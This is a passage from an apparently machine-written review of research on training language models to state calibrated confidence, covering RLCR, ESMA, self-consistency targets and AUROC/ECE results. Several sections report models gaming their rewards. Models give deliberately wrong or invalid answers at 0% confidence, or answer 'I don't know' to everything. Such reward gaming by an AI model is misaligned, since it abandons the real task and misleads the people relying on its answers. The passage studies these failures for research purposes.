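If the training had improved the model's general sense of what it knows, the model should also do better on other tasks that depend on that sense. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by showing the model two questions and asking which one it was more confident of answering correctly. The model doesn't have to give a number in this task, so a habit of writing "0.95" can't affect the result.

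They trained some models only to rate single answers, some only to compare pairs of questions, and some to do both. In the comparison training, the correct choice was the question with the higher consistency score. The table gives the average change, across the three new subjects, in the AUROC of the ratings and in the share of pairs where the model chose correctly.

| Training | GPT-4.1-mini, ratings | GPT-4.1-mini, comparisons | Llama 3.1 70B, ratings | Llama 3.1 70B, comparisons |
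|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.07 | 0.00 |
| Comparisons only | −0.02 | +0.07 | 0.00 | +0.13 |
| Both | +0.08 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.09 |

In both models, training on one task improved only that task. This is surprising, because a model that can rate two questions accurately has all the information it needs to compare them. The researchers conclude that the models learned rating and comparing as separate routines.

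Training on both tasks helped GPT-4.1-mini with each and reduced the ECE of the ratings on new subjects by a further 0.04. Llama's ratings also improved, but its comparisons were worse than after training on comparisons alone. The gains are hard to attribute to a shared skill, because a model that trains on two tasks also sees more examples.

The gap between the tasks was also narrower on familiar subjects. After GPT-4.1-mini was trained only on comparisons, the AUROC of its ratings rose from 0.52 to 0.60 on MMLU-PRO and rose slightly on GSM8K and TriviaQA. After the same training, Llama's ratings improved slightly on MMLU-PRO and got worse on the other two. So there may be some transfer from comparisons to ratings, but it is weak and inconsistent.

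The failure to transfer is compatible with a single internal signal of uncertainty that the model reports in two ways, so it doesn't show that the models have two separate signals. Training could teach a model only to turn that signal into a number. Its ratings would then improve, but its comparisons wouldn't, because it would still lack a good way of using the signal to choose between two questions. The failure does count against the idea that training sharpened a signal that both tasks already use. Steyvers and colleagues leave open whether training on both tasks changes the signal or the reporting.

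Other work supports the idea of a shared signal. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether to answer a question or delegate it carried over to the model's stated confidence, although the training included no confidence numbers. Altering the model's activations along directions related to uncertainty changed its stated confidence but left its accuracy largely the same. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* also reports evidence that stated confidence and decisions to delegate draw on the same internal representation.

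The type of task may explain the different results. A model judges one question at a time when it rates its confidence or decides whether to delegate. To make a comparison, it must assess two questions and then relate them, which may be too different from a rating for the training to carry over.

### A failed experiment and its rescue

The choice of training examples can determine whether this kind of training works at all. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), the stated confidence of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones before training. The model reported near-maximum confidence on 98% of trivia questions, and its AUROC was 0.554. A probe of its activations reached 0.805, so the activations contained information about correctness that the stated confidence did not reflect.

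Cacioli registered the experiment's plan in advance. The model answered each of 2,000 questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli planned to keep only questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training it to give wrong answers.

The fine-tuning clearly failed. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy dropped from 57% to 50%, which meant stopping under the plan's rules. The filter had removed 893 questions, most of which the model always got wrong, and nearly all the remaining examples had a target of 95%. A model can do well on such examples by always writing "95%", which is roughly what this model did before training.

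Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000 questions, and AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. This was not part of the registered plan, so it needs replication, but a control experiment makes it more convincing. Cacioli trained another copy of the model on the same answers and confidence numbers, but shuffled the numbers at random among the questions. Its AUROC was 0.501, about what guessing would give. The improvement therefore depended on matching the confidence numbers to the questions, and not just on learning the format or learning to say "5%" about half the time.

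Hager and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect. When they added up to three wrong answers per question to the training data of one small model, its AUROC rose from 0.723 to 0.757, but its accuracy fell from 53% to 45%. Accuracy also fell in Cacioli's second attempt, from 57% to 50%, so the training changed the answers as well as the confidence in them. The changed answers can't fully explain the higher AUROC, because Cacioli's first attempt lost as much accuracy without improving discrimination.

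After the successful training, Gemma stated almost nothing but 5% or 95%. Most of its training questions had been ones that it got right either every time or never, so most of its targets were at these extremes. On the new questions, the results were:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |

The two numbers separate right answers from wrong ones well. In 60% of pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one is marked 95% and the wrong one 5%. Another 35% are ties, which count as half, so AUROC is 0.60 + 0.175, or about 0.77. But neither number matches how often the answers are right. Answers marked 5% are right more than a fifth of the time, and answers marked 95% are wrong almost a quarter of the time. Cacioli did not report ECE, but it works out to about 0.18.

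The average confidence still matches the accuracy almost exactly, at 50%, because the model is underconfident in one group by about as much as it is overconfident in the other. A correct confidence level therefore doesn't guarantee calibration. Changing the two confidence numbers to match each group's accuracy would fix the calibration, but users still couldn't rank the answers within each group.

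### Errors the model makes every time

Cacioli calls the number of correct answers out of ten a measure of self-consistency, but it differs from the measure that Steyvers and colleagues used. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, Cacioli's target is 5% because none of the answers is correct. Under Steyvers and colleagues' method, the same question gets the highest possible target because the answers are perfectly consistent.

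Suppose the model gives the same answer all ten times to some questions, and 60% of those answers are right. Each answer then gets a target of about 60%, including the 40% that are wrong. Converting consistency to observed accuracy makes the targets calibrated on average, but they can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. A model that learned its targets perfectly would therefore have an AUROC of 0.5 within this group. The wrong answers in this group are also the errors a user is least likely to catch by asking again.

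In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common self-consistent errors are. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the original. Across nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

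In tests on four models, semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. For self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, its AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, which is about chance or worse. Probes trained on the models' activations still reached 0.75 to 0.86 on these errors, so the models contain some information about them that repeated sampling misses.

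More recent models make such errors too. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three extra attempts, while Claude made eight and repeated two. These are too few errors to estimate the rates precisely.

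If a newer model's stated confidence is already more informative than its consistency, training it to state its consistency could make its reports worse. In the same experiment, the two models' stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 without any special training, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among the extra answers. However, three extra answers give a very coarse score, and ten would probably do better.

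Using the answer key for each question, as Cacioli did, seems the obvious remedy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested how well this works in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, and read each prediction from a probe they trained together with the model. The target was the probability the model gave to the right option, so a confident error had a target near zero.

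On arithmetic questions similar to those in training, the predictions followed accuracy almost perfectly. On new topics in science and medicine, they followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For one model on medical questions, predicted accuracy correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with actual accuracy. The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option, even though its training had penalised such overestimates.

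Yax and colleagues also found that the models learned to track consistency early in training, and that this ability carried over to other datasets. The models learned to track accuracy later, and only for questions close to the training data. A better target can therefore teach a model about confident errors in subjects its training covers, but on unfamiliar subjects its confidence may still mostly reflect how consistent its answers are.

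## Reinforcement learning that rewards accurate confidence

The fine-tuning experiments gave a model a target confidence for every training question. Developers can instead let the model state any confidence, then reward it depending on whether the answer was right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) did this with a version of the quadratic rule that experimenters have used to pay people. Its method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), almost eliminated calibration error on the kind of question the model trained on. Discrimination also improved, but it accounts for a small part of the gain, and later experiments with the same reward have had mixed results.

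RLCR changes the usual training for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In the usual method, a program checks each answer, and the model gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the confidence it states. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It is called "ordinary reinforcement learning" below.

### A reward for both the answer and the confidence

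Under RLCR, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. The model writes 32 responses to each question, and the training algorithm makes the responses with above-average rewards more probable.

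If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected reward is

E[R] = p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

= p² − (q − p)²

As under the quadratic rule, honestly reporting the chance p that an answer is right earns the highest average reward, which here is p². An answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.25 on average, and one with an 80% chance earns 0.64. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

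### When calibration rewards encourage wrong answers

The reward needs the point for a right answer. Without it, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being right would earn −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.25 for an answer with a 50% chance and zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong. The model could therefore earn the maximum reward by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues continued training a model on the squared error alone, its accuracy fell to zero, while its Brier score and ECE were perfect.

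Adding a point for right answers doesn't make every proper scoring rule safe. With a logarithmic penalty, the reward is

right answer: 1 + ln q

wrong answer: ln(1 − q)

If an answer has a 50% chance of being right and the model honestly reports q = 0.5, it then earns 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, on average. A deliberately wrong answer with q = 0 earns more, because its reward is ln 1 = 0. The same is true whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

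The logarithmic penalty is a problem because it has no upper limit. At a low stated confidence q, a right answer is penalized more than a wrong one, and the model will prefer better answers only if the bonus for being right is at least as large as the difference. With squared error, the difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1. With the logarithmic rule, it is ln[(1 − q)/q], which grows without limit as q approaches zero. Even the squared penalty becomes unsafe if developers double it, because honestly reporting a probability p of being right then earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below one half.

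Damani and colleagues showed the problem in a toy task. A model saw up to five draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next one. After training with the logarithmic reward, it gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time. But on a realistic set of questions, the same reward lowered accuracy by only a few points.

Tan, Lin and colleagues found the same failure on realistic questions in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on questions about a set of paragraphs, two of which they had removed at random. Accuracy was 42% with the right-or-wrong reward and 9.5% with the logarithmic one. The model gave up most readily on hard questions, where accuracy fell from 21% to 2%, compared with a fall from 63% to 20% on easy ones.

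This failed model had an AUROC of 0.97. It separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly because it no longer produced real attempts at most questions and gave those answers almost no confidence. A high AUROC after reinforcement learning is therefore a good sign only if accuracy has not fallen.

### What a rising reward can mean

The average reward under RLCR is the model's accuracy minus its Brier score. Splitting the Brier score into its parts gives

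average reward = accuracy² + resolution − calibration error

so the reward can rise because the model answers better, discriminates better or is better calibrated.

Reporter A from the opening example, who is right 60% of the time and always states 90% confidence, earns 0.27 per answer. Reporter B, who always states 60%, earns 0.36. Reporter C, who states 80% for the stronger half of the answers and 40% for the weaker half, earns 0.40. As with the Brier score, correcting the overall confidence level adds more to the reward (0.09) than separating stronger answers from weaker ones (0.04).

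B could also reach 0.40 without any discrimination, by getting 63 answers right instead of 60 and stating 63% confidence in every answer. A rise from 0.27 to 0.40 during training therefore doesn't show whether the model has learned to recognise its errors. In Damani and colleagues' main experiment, the rewards for correctness and calibration both rose smoothly, but AUROC is needed to determine how much of the improvement came from better discrimination.

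### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They showed the model eight paragraphs with each question. These included both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They trained another copy on 15,000 mathematics problems.

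The experiments compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning and with two other ways to get confidence scores from the ordinarily trained model. One used a classifier, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The other used the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

The table shows the results of training on HotpotQA. The test questions came with both relevant paragraphs. The "new" columns are averages over six other datasets, which cover trivia, obscure facts, everyday knowledge, graduate-level science and two kinds of mathematics.

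| Source of confidence | Accuracy | New: accuracy | AUROC | New: AUROC | ECE | New: ECE | Brier | New: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 39.7% | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary RL, stated | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary RL, token probability | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
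| Ordinary RL, classifier | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 56.2% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model stated close to 100% confidence in all its answers. Its Brier score matched its error rate, as it would for a model that always claims certainty. Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. It did on the new datasets, but on HotpotQA expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose by 23 points while confidence, already high, had little room to rise.

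RLCR kept nearly all of the accuracy gain and lowered the Brier score on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.21. A model that stated 62% confidence for every answer would have scored about 0.235. The correct confidence level therefore accounts for roughly five sixths of the improvement, and discrimination for the remaining sixth. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is still substantial, and higher accuracy can't explain it, because accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

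The confidence level was much less reliable on the new datasets. Giving every answer in a dataset a confidence equal to the model's accuracy on that dataset would have produced an average Brier score of about 0.17, better than RLCR's 0.21. But nobody knows those accuracies in advance, and stating 56% on all six datasets would have scored 0.25.

Calibration scores can be misleading, as the everyday-knowledge questions show. Both trained models got about 91% of these questions right. ECE was lower after ordinary reinforcement learning (0.09) than after RLCR (0.30) simply because the ordinarily trained model was nearly certain of its answers and most of them were right. But RLCR's confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.50, which is chance level, for the ordinarily trained model.

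### Whether the model learned anything new

On HotpotQA, token probabilities from the ordinarily trained model had a slightly higher AUROC (0.72) than the RLCR model's stated confidence. The gain there could therefore come entirely from better reporting of information the model already had. Results on the new datasets are harder to interpret, because token probabilities did better than RLCR on both mathematics datasets but worse on trivia, where their AUROC was 0.50 and RLCR's was 0.73.

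The classifier did about as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, given the margins of error. After training on mathematics, the classifier did better on mathematics problems, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. RLCR did better on unfamiliar subjects, with an AUROC of 0.68 after training on HotpotQA and 0.60 after training on mathematics, compared with 0.58 and 0.55 for the classifier. RLCR also needs only one model instead of two.

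Damani and colleagues suggest that writing about uncertainty may help confidence carry over to new subjects. When they told the RLCR model to skip its uncertainty analysis, ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the new datasets, but they didn't report AUROC for this test. They also trained classifiers to predict correctness from the models' written responses. The analysis helped small classifiers but not one with 7 billion parameters, which could apparently extract the same information from the solution itself.

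Better analyses may still help. Before RLCR training on mathematics, one model learned to imitate 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78. On new datasets it rose from 0.60 to 0.66, but accuracy fell from 51% to 44%, mainly because the model often put a stray number in place of its answer. A one-line warning in the prompt restored most of the accuracy and lowered AUROC to 0.62, so some of the AUROC gain probably came from errors that were easy to spot.

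The choice of training questions matters too. The HotpotQA model's AUROC was 0.80 on test questions with missing paragraphs, like those in training, and 0.69 when both relevant paragraphs were present. Part of its skill was probably detecting when information it needed was missing.

The same training produced less discrimination on HotpotQA in two other models. OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had an AUROC of 0.51 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.58 after RLCR. Its Brier score of 0.24 was no better than it would have been if the model had stated its average accuracy every time. Qwen3-8B's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.58, but the model was still clearly overconfident. Both gained more on the new datasets, where AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.65 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.62 to 0.71 for Qwen3-8B.

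One of Damani and colleagues' comparison methods changed almost only the model's confidence level. They took Qwen2.5-7B after ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it further, rewarding only low squared error in its stated confidence. To protect its answers, they applied this training only to the analysis and the confidence number. Accuracy stayed at 62%, and ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.08. The Brier score improved from 0.37 to 0.24, about what the model would get by always stating 62% confidence, while AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. Damani and colleagues suspect that the model's responses varied too little after ordinary reinforcement learning for it to learn from them.

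### The same reward in other experiments

Three later studies tested the RLCR reward on other models or questions. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence before training, after ordinary reinforcement learning, and after training with the RLCR reward.

| Study | Model | Test questions | Before | Ordinary RL | RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* | Qwen3-4B | hard competition mathematics | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
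| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | obscure facts (new) | 0.56 | not reported | 0.70 |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | mathematics | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | HotpotQA | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA, paragraphs missing | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC* | Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | six new datasets | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
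| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | mathematics | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | six new datasets | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The RLCR reward gave a higher AUROC than ordinary reinforcement learning in every comparison. But in five of the nine rows, it improved little or not at all on the model before training. Its main benefit in those rows was avoiding the drop in AUROC that ordinary reinforcement learning caused.

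Lee and Lee's results for Qwen2.5-7B are especially discouraging because Damani and colleagues used the same model. Training on mathematics cut its ECE on mathematics from 0.54 to 0.22 but left its AUROC at 0.58. After training on HotpotQA, its AUROC on that dataset was 0.57, compared with 0.69 in Damani and colleagues' experiment. The two teams' test sets and training details differ, so it isn't clear why the original gain was so much larger.

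### Averaging over thresholds

Wu and colleagues arrived at the RLCR reward differently, starting from a proposal by Kalai and colleagues. The proposal was to tell a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, with a larger penalty for errors at higher thresholds. Wu and colleagues first trained a model this way, with a random threshold for each question, but its refusals hardly depended on the threshold.

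They then had the model answer every question and state a confidence q, and they applied the threshold themselves, treating the answer as a refusal whenever q was below t. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and a refusal earns 2t − 1. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the rewards are

right answer: q + ∫ from q to 1 of (2t − 1) dt = 2q − q²

wrong answer: −q + ∫ from q to 1 of (2t − 1) dt = −q²

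These are the RLCR rewards, since 1 − (1 − q)² equals 2q − q². A model that does well under RLCR therefore has confidence that suits users with many different tolerances for error.

Their gains in AUROC are among the largest in the table. On the hard mathematics problems, accuracy also rose from 29% to 40%, which may explain a little of the gain. Accuracy can't explain the gain on obscure facts, where it stayed at about 6%. The model had trained only on mathematics, so some of its improved discrimination carried over to a very different subject. But its confidence was still far too high on the obscure facts, with a smoothed version of ECE at 0.46 and nearly all of its answers wrong.

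Wu and colleagues also found that a model can acquire much of this information without any reward for confidence. The algorithm they used, PPO, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward a response will earn. When the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, this prediction is in effect an estimate of the chance that it is right. Used as a confidence score, the critic's prediction had an AUROC of 0.88 on the hard mathematics problems and 0.73 on the obscure facts. Stated confidence under the RLCR reward had AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.70.

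In another version, the model stated a confidence for each step of its solution, and the lowest of these counted as its confidence in the whole solution. The program still checked only the final answer, but the AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.62 to 0.79, with GPT-5 judging which steps were right.

### Changing the shape of the penalty

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards encourage both honest confidence and the best possible answer. They let the reward for a right answer be any function f(q) and the reward for a wrong one be any function g(q). Honest reporting requires the slopes of the two functions to balance at every confidence level:

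q × f′(q) + (1 − q) × g′(q) = 0

In addition, f must not fall and g must not rise as q increases. At the lowest confidence, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. Many rewards meet these conditions. They all have the same ideal report but differ in how heavily they penalize reports that are too high or too low.

As expected, rewards that were more lenient on overconfidence generally produced more confident models. On mathematics, stricter rewards also improved discrimination. AUROC rose from 0.67 with the most lenient of these rewards to 0.82 with the RLCR reward and 0.85 with the strictest, while accuracy stayed at about 67%. AUROC did not rise steadily in this way on the other datasets. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the strictest reward reduced accuracy to 26%, compared with 42% for the right-or-wrong reward.

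Tan and colleagues divided the mathematics problems into three groups by how often a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, could solve them. With the RLCR reward, AUROC was 0.82 overall but between 0.68 and 0.72 within each group. Using each group's average accuracy as the confidence for every problem in it would also give an AUROC of about 0.82, so much of the overall figure comes from the mix of easy and hard problems. But the model could also tell its right answers from its wrong ones within each group, which it could barely do after ordinary reinforcement learning (0.52).

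### A second confidence number

RL-ARC, Lee and Lee's own method, asks for the model's confidence in its reasoning, r, as well as its confidence in its answer, q. It subtracts a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

right answer: a × (q − r)²

wrong answer: b × r²

The constants a and b set the strength of the two penalties. The aim is to make the model confident in an answer only if it is also confident in the reasoning behind it.

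For Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC mainly improved calibration. On new datasets, ECE fell from 0.20 with RLCR to 0.16, while AUROC stayed at 0.54. For Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC improved both calibration and AUROC, which rose from 0.76 to 0.83 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.69 on new datasets, while accuracy stayed almost the same. A separately trained estimator also reached an AUROC of 0.83 on mathematics but only 0.57 on the new datasets, which again suggests that training the model itself helps mostly on unfamiliar subjects.

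With the added penalties, the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. If a and b are both 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right gets the highest average reward by stating 48% for its answer and 29% for its reasoning. This pressure towards lower numbers can improve calibration on new subjects, where models tend to be overconfident, without helping users find the errors. But it probably doesn't fully explain the lower ECE. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and Lee kept only the penalty for wrong answers, which doesn't reward understating q, and ECE on the new datasets was 0.15. Perhaps a model that has just written a low number for its reasoning tends to write a lower one for its answer too.

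### Why people and models may have responded differently

The RLCR reward is the rule that Carpenter and colleagues used to pay people, plus a point for a correct answer and minus a constant. People choosing between two images don't need the extra point, because someone who is unsure which image is brighter can't be sure of picking the wrong one either, and so gains nothing by trying to be wrong.

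The confidence level changed a great deal in both cases. Discrimination improved in some of the models, but the replication with people found no improvement. The model results show that a score for each answer can be enough to make a model's stated confidence more informative, without anyone telling it which cues to use. Because the experiments differed in other important ways, they don't show that models are better than people at learning to monitor themselves.

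Carpenter and colleagues' participants did 2,160 training trials and saw their points only once every 27 trials. In the HotpotQA experiment, the algorithm scored about 640,000 responses individually. A program also kept the human task at a nearly constant difficulty, while the models saw a mixture of easy and hard questions and could raise their AUROC by learning to tell easy questions from hard ones. The models also had more room to improve. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B gave near-certain confidence ratings to all its answers, even though its token probabilities contained useful information, whereas people's ratings already distinguished some of their right answers from their errors before training.

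In one version, Damani and colleagues trained only the confidence reports, not the answers. This version most closely matches the human experiments, and its result was also the most similar to theirs. The confidence level improved a lot, but discrimination hardly improved.

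## Whether a trained model reads its own knowledge or the difficulty of the question

A model can raise its AUROC by learning which kinds of question models usually get wrong, such as those about minor historical figures, without learning anything about its own knowledge. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compare this with a person who speaks only English and keeps a spreadsheet of how often a friend makes mistakes in each foreign language. The person can recognise a language by its sound, look up the friend's error rate and predict the mistakes fairly well without understanding the language.

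Confidence based on question difficulty is useful, but anyone with the same data on difficulty could produce it. It also fails on exceptions, such as an obscure fact that this model happens to have learned or a well-known one that it gets wrong. To be right about those, the confidence has to depend on something about the model itself, and a rise in AUROC doesn't show whether it does.

### Training a model to judge whether it knows

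Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained small open models directly to judge whether they knew the answer to a question. They asked the model a trivia question in one prompt, and in a separate prompt they asked whether it knew the answer, allowing only "yes" or "no" as a reply. The model couldn't see its answer to the trivia question when it made this judgment.

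Their method, Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment (ESMA), improves the model by trial and error instead of calculating how each weight should change:

1. Make 32 copies of the model and add a little random noise to every weight in each copy.
2. Have each copy answer 256 trivia questions and judge, in separate prompts, whether it knows the answers.
3. Score each copy on its answers and judgments together.
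4. Move the original model's weights towards the noise in the high-scoring copies and away from the noise in the low-scoring ones.

In symbols, the new weights are

θ_new = θ_old + (α/N) × Σ Fᵢ εᵢ

where εᵢ is the noise in copy i, Fᵢ is its score relative to the other copies, N is the number of copies and α sets the size of the step. Park and colleagues repeated the cycle 750 times, with this reward for each question:

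| | Model replies "yes" | Model replies "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer is right | 2 | 1 |
| Its answer is wrong | 0 | 1 |

The reward is one point for a right answer plus one point for a judgment that agrees with the outcome. As in RLCR, the point for a right answer keeps the model from earning the maximum by giving wrong answers on purpose, which here would mean judging every answer "no". When Park and colleagues left out that point, the model soon answered every trivia question with "I don't know". With smaller steps the collapse was partial, and accuracy fell from 43% to 36%.

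Under the joint reward, a model with a chance p of being right earns 2p on average by replying "yes" and 1 by replying "no". "Yes" therefore earns more on average when p is above one half, and a deliberate error never earns more than an honest attempt. Subtracting 1 from the joint reward gives the RLCR reward with confidence limited to 0% or 100%, so the two methods reward nearly the same behavior. ESMA differs mainly in separating the two prompts and in how it searches for better weights.

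### Large gains on one score and smaller ones on another

Park and colleagues' main measure, d′type2, applies the formula for d′ to the model's yes/no judgments of its own answers. The hit rate is how often the model replies "yes" when its answer is right, and the false-alarm rate is how often it replies "yes" when its answer is wrong. A score of zero means it replies "yes" equally often in both cases, so the judgments carry no information about whether the answer is right. The table gives results on trivia questions before and after ESMA, with AUROC calculated from the probability the model assigns to "yes".

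| Model | Accuracy | d′type2 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.9% → 41.9% | 0.20 → 0.93 | 0.67 → 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% → 51.2% | 0.29 → 1.02 | 0.60 → 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% → 60.7% | 0.64 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.75 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 46.8% → 59.1% | 0.21 → 0.88 | 0.65 → 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.0% → 76.2% | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.71 → 0.77 |

The smallest model gives the clearest result because its accuracy hardly changed. The published figures imply that its hit rate (how often it claimed to know the answer to questions it got right) stayed at 58%, while its false-alarm rate (how often it claimed to know the answer to questions it got wrong) fell from 50% to 23%.

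But d′type2 exaggerates the change. It rose by 0.73 in the smallest model (1.5B) and by only 0.05 in Qwen2.5-14B, although AUROC rose by similar amounts, 0.08 and 0.06. The measures disagree because d′type2 describes a single cut-off, the point at which the model switches from "no" to "yes". Moving the cut-off leaves d′type2 unchanged only if confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true of real models. Before training, the 1.5B model's probability of "yes" ranked its answers fairly well, but splitting them at the cut-off did little to separate right from wrong. Under the bell-curve assumption, the rise in AUROC from 0.67 to 0.75 corresponds to a rise in d′type2 from about 0.63 to about 0.96. On this estimate, better discrimination across the whole range of confidence accounts for less than half of the published gain.

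The same caution applies to the commercial models that Park and colleagues tested for comparison, all from late 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95, GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68, so the trained 3B model, at 1.02, beat all three. The commercial models answered between 85% and 93% of the questions correctly, which left few errors to detect, and Gemini replied "yes" to 96% of them. Claude replied "no" more often and caught almost half of its errors that way, but 82% of its "no" replies were for questions it answered correctly. No AUROC is available for these models, so it isn't clear whether they lack the information or set the cut-off badly.

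### Checks against shortcuts

A model might pass the yes/no test by adapting to its wording. Park and colleagues therefore added a line to the trivia prompt allowing the model to reply "I don't know", an option ESMA training had never included. They measured how often the model declined questions it couldn't answer and attempted those it could. This agreement rose from 52% to 65% in the 1.5B model, 60% to 78% in the 3B and 60% to 67% in the 7B, so the training evidently affected more than the model's responses to one wording. But unlike AUROC, agreement also changes when a model declines more or fewer questions overall.

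The 1.5B model also improved on three other sets of factual questions without further training. On one of them, its d′type2 rose from 0.30 to 1.12 while its accuracy fell from 43% to 40%. These gains can't come from rules of thumb that work only on the training set, but they could come from the general rule that obscure questions are hard, which holds for any trivia.

To deal with that rule, Park and colleagues used questions about invented events. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B half of the questions and answers, which raised its accuracy on the set from 1% to 52%. They then applied ESMA using only ordinary trivia. On the questions about invented events, d′type2 rose from 0.20 to 0.65, and accuracy was 51%.

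The test with invented facts is designed with much better controls than the 3B result on ordinary trivia. On the trivia, accuracy rose from 36% to 51%, which could raise a discrimination score by itself. On the invented facts, accuracy stayed level, and the model could not have learned from earlier reading which ones were hard. It may still have recognised the wording of questions it had trained on, and so judged by familiarity instead of checking what it could recall.

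The figures are harder to trust. Park and colleagues report that the share of yes/no judgments matching the outcome on the invented facts fell from 53.9% to 49.0%. A model that always replied "no" would have matched on 48.9%, the share of its answers that were wrong. A d′type2 of 0.65 is compatible with a 49.0% match rate only if the model replied "yes" to fewer than one question in a thousand. Unless one of the numbers is a misprint, the score depends on very few "yes" replies, and a few more on questions it had answered wrongly could have reduced the score to zero. An AUROC for this test would show whether the model had become better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones.

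### Other training methods on the same task

Park and colleagues argue that ordinary training can't optimise two replies in separate prompts, because it has no way to calculate a gradient across them. Their appendix compares ESMA with three standard methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Method | d′type2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 42.9% |
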